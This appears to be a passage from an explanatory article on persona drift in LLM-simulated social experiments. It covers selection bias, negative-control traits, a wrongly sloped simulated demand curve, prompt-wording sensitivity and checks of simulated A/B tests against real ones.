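The simulated success rate is 46% with the advice and 32% without it, a gap of 14 points. Yet the advice raises any given person's chance by only 5 points. The other 9 arise because the advised group has 30 points more ambitious people, who have a 30-point advantage (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Lin and colleagues call this part selection bias, and show that

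effect on a fixed population = observed difference − average selection bias.

The average covers two ways of calculating the bias, one with everybody advised and one with nobody advised. Both give 9 points here. Drift can also hide a benefit, for instance if advice to study makes the model portray someone struggling at school.

### Asking about traits that should not move

Researchers cannot list every trait a model has inferred, but they can ask the simulated people about some of them. A message cannot change a person's race, so if simulated people report a different mix of races after one message than after another, the model is simulating different people. Epidemiologists call such a measure a negative control outcome, which means that the treatment should not affect it but the hidden differences the researcher is worried about should.

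Lin and colleagues measure the shift with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(*z* | *A* = 1, *L*) − P(*z* | *A* = 0, *L*)|,

where *z* runs over the possible answers. In this invented example, simulated people name their political party after reading one of two messages.

| Party | After message 1 | After message 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Democrat | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
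| Independent | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The distance is half of 40 points, or 0.20. One answer in five would have to change to make the two columns match.

The measured distance is almost never zero, even without drift. If a trait has two equally likely values, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 answers per message and about 0.25 with five. Researchers can estimate the distance due to chance by comparing two batches of answers to the same message.

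Lin and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the survey experiment, they gave the model the age and sex of a real survey respondent and one of two statements about immigration, one stressing national security and the other stressing what immigrants contribute to the economy. They then asked whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked for the simulated respondent's race, citizenship, party and ideology, and views on five other issues, such as gun violence.

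In the recommendation experiment, the simulated person asked an AI agent for a book or a film. The agent had instructions to discuss a particular title with either a positive or a negative bias. After several turns, the simulated person rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls were the same four personal traits and whether the person had already heard of the title.

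The researchers tested two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 100 personas with 30 trials each in every setting, except for Gemini, which had 10 personas with five trials each. Most models showed substantial distances. Gemma 3 4B's distance was particularly large in the survey, but it and GPT-OSS-20B drifted very little with films. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they infer less from context, but Gemma 3 4B's large survey distance does not fit that explanation well.

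Reading about national security could change a person's view of terrorism, and might even lead them to call themselves more conservative. Race is a cleaner control because reading can't change it. But the model answered each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer about race shows only what it infers when asked. That inference may have played no part in its answer about immigration.

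### Filling in the missing details

An obvious remedy is to state more traits, so the model has less to infer. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people for further details, pooled the answers from the two conditions, picked one set at random, and wrote it into the persona for both. They added two details at a time, first general ones such as region and income, then answers to 20 questions related to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants.

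Drift in the survey eventually fell, but for some models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. Adding religion and the topical questions was more effective at reducing it. In the recommendation experiment, drift fell clearly for Gemma 4 31B but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the messages also changed during the early rounds and then stabilized. This suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates, though an estimate can stabilize while some bias remains.

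A prompt can also control the trait it states while changing others. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives an example in which changing only a simulated user's stated attitude to risk can also change the user's choice of phone-case colour. Asking users about their attitude to risk would not reveal the problem, because they would report the intended attitude. Specifying every other preference would not fully solve it, because a realistic population includes people who have no preference.

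### A demand curve that slopes the wrong way

Drift is easier to judge when there are human answers to compare with. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first appeared in 2023), Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer in a grocery store. The model decided whether to buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and answered 50 times for each combination of product and price. About 1,000 people answered the same kind of question, with prices set at random. People bought less as prices rose, while the model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded.

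To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in other facts about the shopping trip. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These associations are plausible in real shops, where a high price may just mean an expensive shop. But they confound an experiment on price, because a shopper who paid just as much last time and sees that the other brand is also expensive has little reason to refuse.

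Adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curve but did not fix it. For Coca-Cola, the researchers also included a competing brand's price of $8.26 in the prompt. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Real customers often don't know or care what the other brand costs, but the prompt had drawn attention to it.

A test against a panel of real people showed the same trade-off. With 14 demographic traits in the prompt, the predicted chance of a purchase was wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. As the researchers added more psychological traits, the error rose again to about 20 points. They suspect the model gave too much weight to traits that matter little in a supermarket.

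Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that an experimenter set the price to $5 or that the customer happened to find it at $5. These situations can have different correct answers, and when they do, no model can be right about both from the same text. They propose telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer does not know this.

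With the new prompt, GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, on a scale where 1 is a complete miss. Other GPT models improved by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so some of the improvement may come from the role. An error of 0.397 is still very large. Training the model on human answers about other types of product helped far more, cutting the error to 0.134 with the old prompt and 0.113 with the new one.

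Describing the experiment to a model makes sense when the model forecasts a single choice. It makes less sense in AIvilization, because an agent there has to act in character for weeks and would behave differently if told about the experiment.

### Is drift a form of confounding?

Lin and colleagues call drift confounding, and their subtitle describes a simulated experiment as an observational study. Whether that is right depends on the question. Among the people in the training data, ambition can be a confounder:

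advice ← ambition → good job.

In a randomised simulation, a program chooses the text, and the model's inferences cannot affect that choice. The diagram becomes

advice → inferred ambition → good job.

Here the advice works partly through ambition. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the learned association creates a path from the treatment through the inferred traits.

In the earlier example, the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the advice's effect on these agents, which is 14 points. Holding ambition constant would remove a real part of that effect, just as holding the education score constant would. But the advice would have an effect of only 5 points on people with fixed traits, so the other 9 points are bias if the experiment is used to study such people.

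The example assumes that advice cannot make people more ambitious. If it can, the increase in ambition is also part of the effect on people. An estimate of that effect must exclude any change in traits that were settled before the message arrived, such as upbringing or earlier grades.

### What the study advice may tell an agent

In AIvilization, the message "Do not take a job until your education score reaches 110; study first" tells an agent what to do, but it may also lead the model to play the agent as an ambitious character who plans ahead. Such an agent might save for better housing or apply for harder jobs, although the message mentions neither. The change could also last, because the model's first-day inference about the agent's character could become part of the agent's portrait.

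An owner benefits whether the advice works by informing the agent or by changing its character, but would still gain from knowing which. If the information is what helps, a plain statement of the education requirements should help about as much. Telling the agent that it is ambitious, without mentioning studying, might help if the change in character is what matters.

A trial could test both with two independent draws per agent, like the proposed trial of study and housing advice. One draw would decide whether the agent receives a plain statement of the requirements, and the other whether it receives a sentence about ambition. This would measure each text's effect, but it would not split the original instruction's effect exactly, since that wording may convey both ideas more or less strongly than the separate texts do.

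A new agent should be easier to recast than one whose portrait already describes its habits in detail, because the model has more to fill in. The experimenters could check this by giving the same instruction to new and established agents. They could also have copies of the instructed agents describe their own character. A shift in those descriptions would help explain how the advice works if the study is about the agents themselves, but if the study uses them to predict what school leavers would do, the shift would be a warning that they may no longer represent those school leavers.

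### One text is one sample of an idea

A trial of advice to study tests a specific wording, so its result may not support the general claim that such advice helps. "Study before you work" and "Put your education first and look for a job later" express much the same idea but could have different effects.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence. It simulated agents exchanging opinions about free markets and planned economies, and compared the results with a mathematical model of how opinions spread. After each exchange, a prompt converted the agent's written opinion back into a number. The original prompt asked whether the opinion was on side 1, and to answer −1 if it wasn't. A new version asked whether the opinion was 1 or −1.

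With Llama 2 and 20 fully connected agents, this small change raised the share of opinions on the wrong side from 11.8% to 44.0%. In three networks with fewer connections, the share rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. The change affected how the simulation read the agents' opinions, so prompts that only measure an outcome need testing too.

Newer models can be just as sensitive. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The prompt always described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation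 by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Each condition had 30 runs, so chance cannot plausibly explain the largest gaps. But changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test robustness separately for each claim and each model. They recommend that researchers register the variations in advance, then report which results survived and which variations they did not test.

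*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tested 26 wordings of each rule in a game where four agents decide how much to put into a shared pot. Every wording that told agents to maximise their own money made them contribute less often, by 79 percentage points on average. The wordings about disliking unequal outcomes had an average effect near zero, as half raised contributions and half lowered them.

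Some of that disagreement is probably noise. Each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 of the experiment's 268 configurations, and an estimate from ten configurations would have a standard error of roughly 9 points. A sentence's position also mattered. An instruction to contribute what the agent expected from others raised the rate of contributing by 12 points when placed at the end of the agent's description, but by only about 4 when placed near the beginning.

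Psychologists call the underlying mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat the stimuli they used as the only possible ones. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies this to language models and recommends sampling each prompt repeatedly and separating the variation due to the prompt, the model and the random choice of words. With one answer per prompt, researchers can't tell whether a good answer is due to the prompt or to chance.

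For the study advice, the experimenters could write ten versions and randomly assign one to each instructed agent. If *s* is the standard error due to the limited number of agents, τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between wordings, and *K* is the number of wordings, then the standard error for the idea as a whole is about

√(*s*² + τ²/*K*).

With 1,250 agents per group, *s* is about 1.8 points. If τ is 4 points, a trial with one wording estimates the idea's effect with a standard error of 4.4 points. Splitting the same number of agents across ten wordings, with 125 per group for each, reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. Adding agents to the trial with one wording could never bring the error below 4 points.

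The versions must all keep the same content, including the target score and the order of study and work. People who have not seen any results should check this before the trial. There should also be several versions of the neutral message, since an odd effect of a single neutral text would distort every comparison. With only 125 agents per version, the experimenters should not pick a winner afterwards, because much of the leading version's advantage would be due to luck.

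An owner who plans to send one exact sentence needs to know only that sentence's effect. If the platform wants to recommend the idea and let owners word it themselves, it needs the average effect across wordings. That average still includes any drift that all the versions share, so even with many paraphrases it measures an effect on agents rather than on people.

### Checking simulated trials against real ones

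Simulations can predict the results of human experiments quite well. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 studies in the United States, in which effects predicted with GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The predictions were systematically too large, but that does not in itself lower a correlation. Predictions that were all exactly ten times the real effects would have a correlation of 1.

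The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (ICML 2026) argues that a good prediction does not show what produced it. Suppose simulated school leavers do better after being advised to study. The model may be repeating a pattern from its training data, or playing the obedient character that the prompt seems to call for. The result may also have emerged from interactions between the agents. Any of these could produce the same success rates.

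The difference matters when conditions change. If a new quota limited the number of good jobs, a simulation in which agents competed for them could reflect the limit, while one that repeated a familiar pattern might keep predicting success. The paper accepts that simulations can provide hypotheses and forecasts, but argues that they need explicit, testable assumptions to count as evidence about people.

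*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that resemblance to past human results cannot rule out systematic bias, and that a model may have memorised published findings. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats the simulated answer as a surrogate, a substitute measurement for the human outcome. In its framework, treatment is random in both the simulated sample and the human experiment, but random assignment cannot establish how the surrogate relates to what people do.

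Amazon researchers have tested that link on a large scale. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past comparisons of marketing material, such as different banners, and measured how often people clicked. Each simulation had 1,000 agents, every one based on a real customer from the original test. They split the error into two parts:

total error = (simulator's effect for all customers − real effect) + (estimate from 1,000 agents − simulator's effect for all customers).

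More agents reduce only the second part. Persona drift belongs to the first.

The simulations got the direction right in 70% of the comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Sign overlap, which compares the probability of a positive effect in the real and simulated results, was also 0.70. On the more practical choice between "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the simulations matched the real test only 41% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The standard error was 6 points, so this is weak evidence of skill. The simulated effects were also much too large, with an average error several times the typical real effect.

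Hut and Masoero showed every agent both versions of the material, which made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller than with separate groups. This removes differences between the written personas from the comparison, but the model may still not portray the same person each time. For example, a banner offering members 20% off might lead it to portray a keen bargain hunter. Such drift could be one reason the simulated customers reacted too strongly, though Hut and Masoero did not test this.

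To correct the size of the effects, the researchers first simulated a period before each test, when no customer had seen the new material, and compared the simulated clicks with the real ones. They then used this comparison to adjust the results of the simulated test. Suppose 3% of customers whose agents click also click in reality, compared with 1% of other customers. If a new banner raises simulated clicks from 20% to 30%, the corrected rates are 1.4% and 1.6%, so the estimated effect falls from 10 percentage points to 0.2.

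In 16 of the experiments, this kind of correction cut the squared error about 77-fold, after allowing for noise in the real results. But most of the real effects were small, so shrinking every prediction towards zero would reduce the error even if the predictions contained no information about which banner was better. In the example, the correction also leaves the direction of the predicted effect unchanged, so it could not fix a prediction that the wrong banner was better.

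These tests covered one company, one kind of marketing and outcomes that were already known. Hut and Masoero point out that before a new test, nobody knows exactly which customers will see the material. Anyone using AIvilization to predict how study advice affects people would need a similar record of past trials that gave such advice to randomly chosen real students or job seekers.
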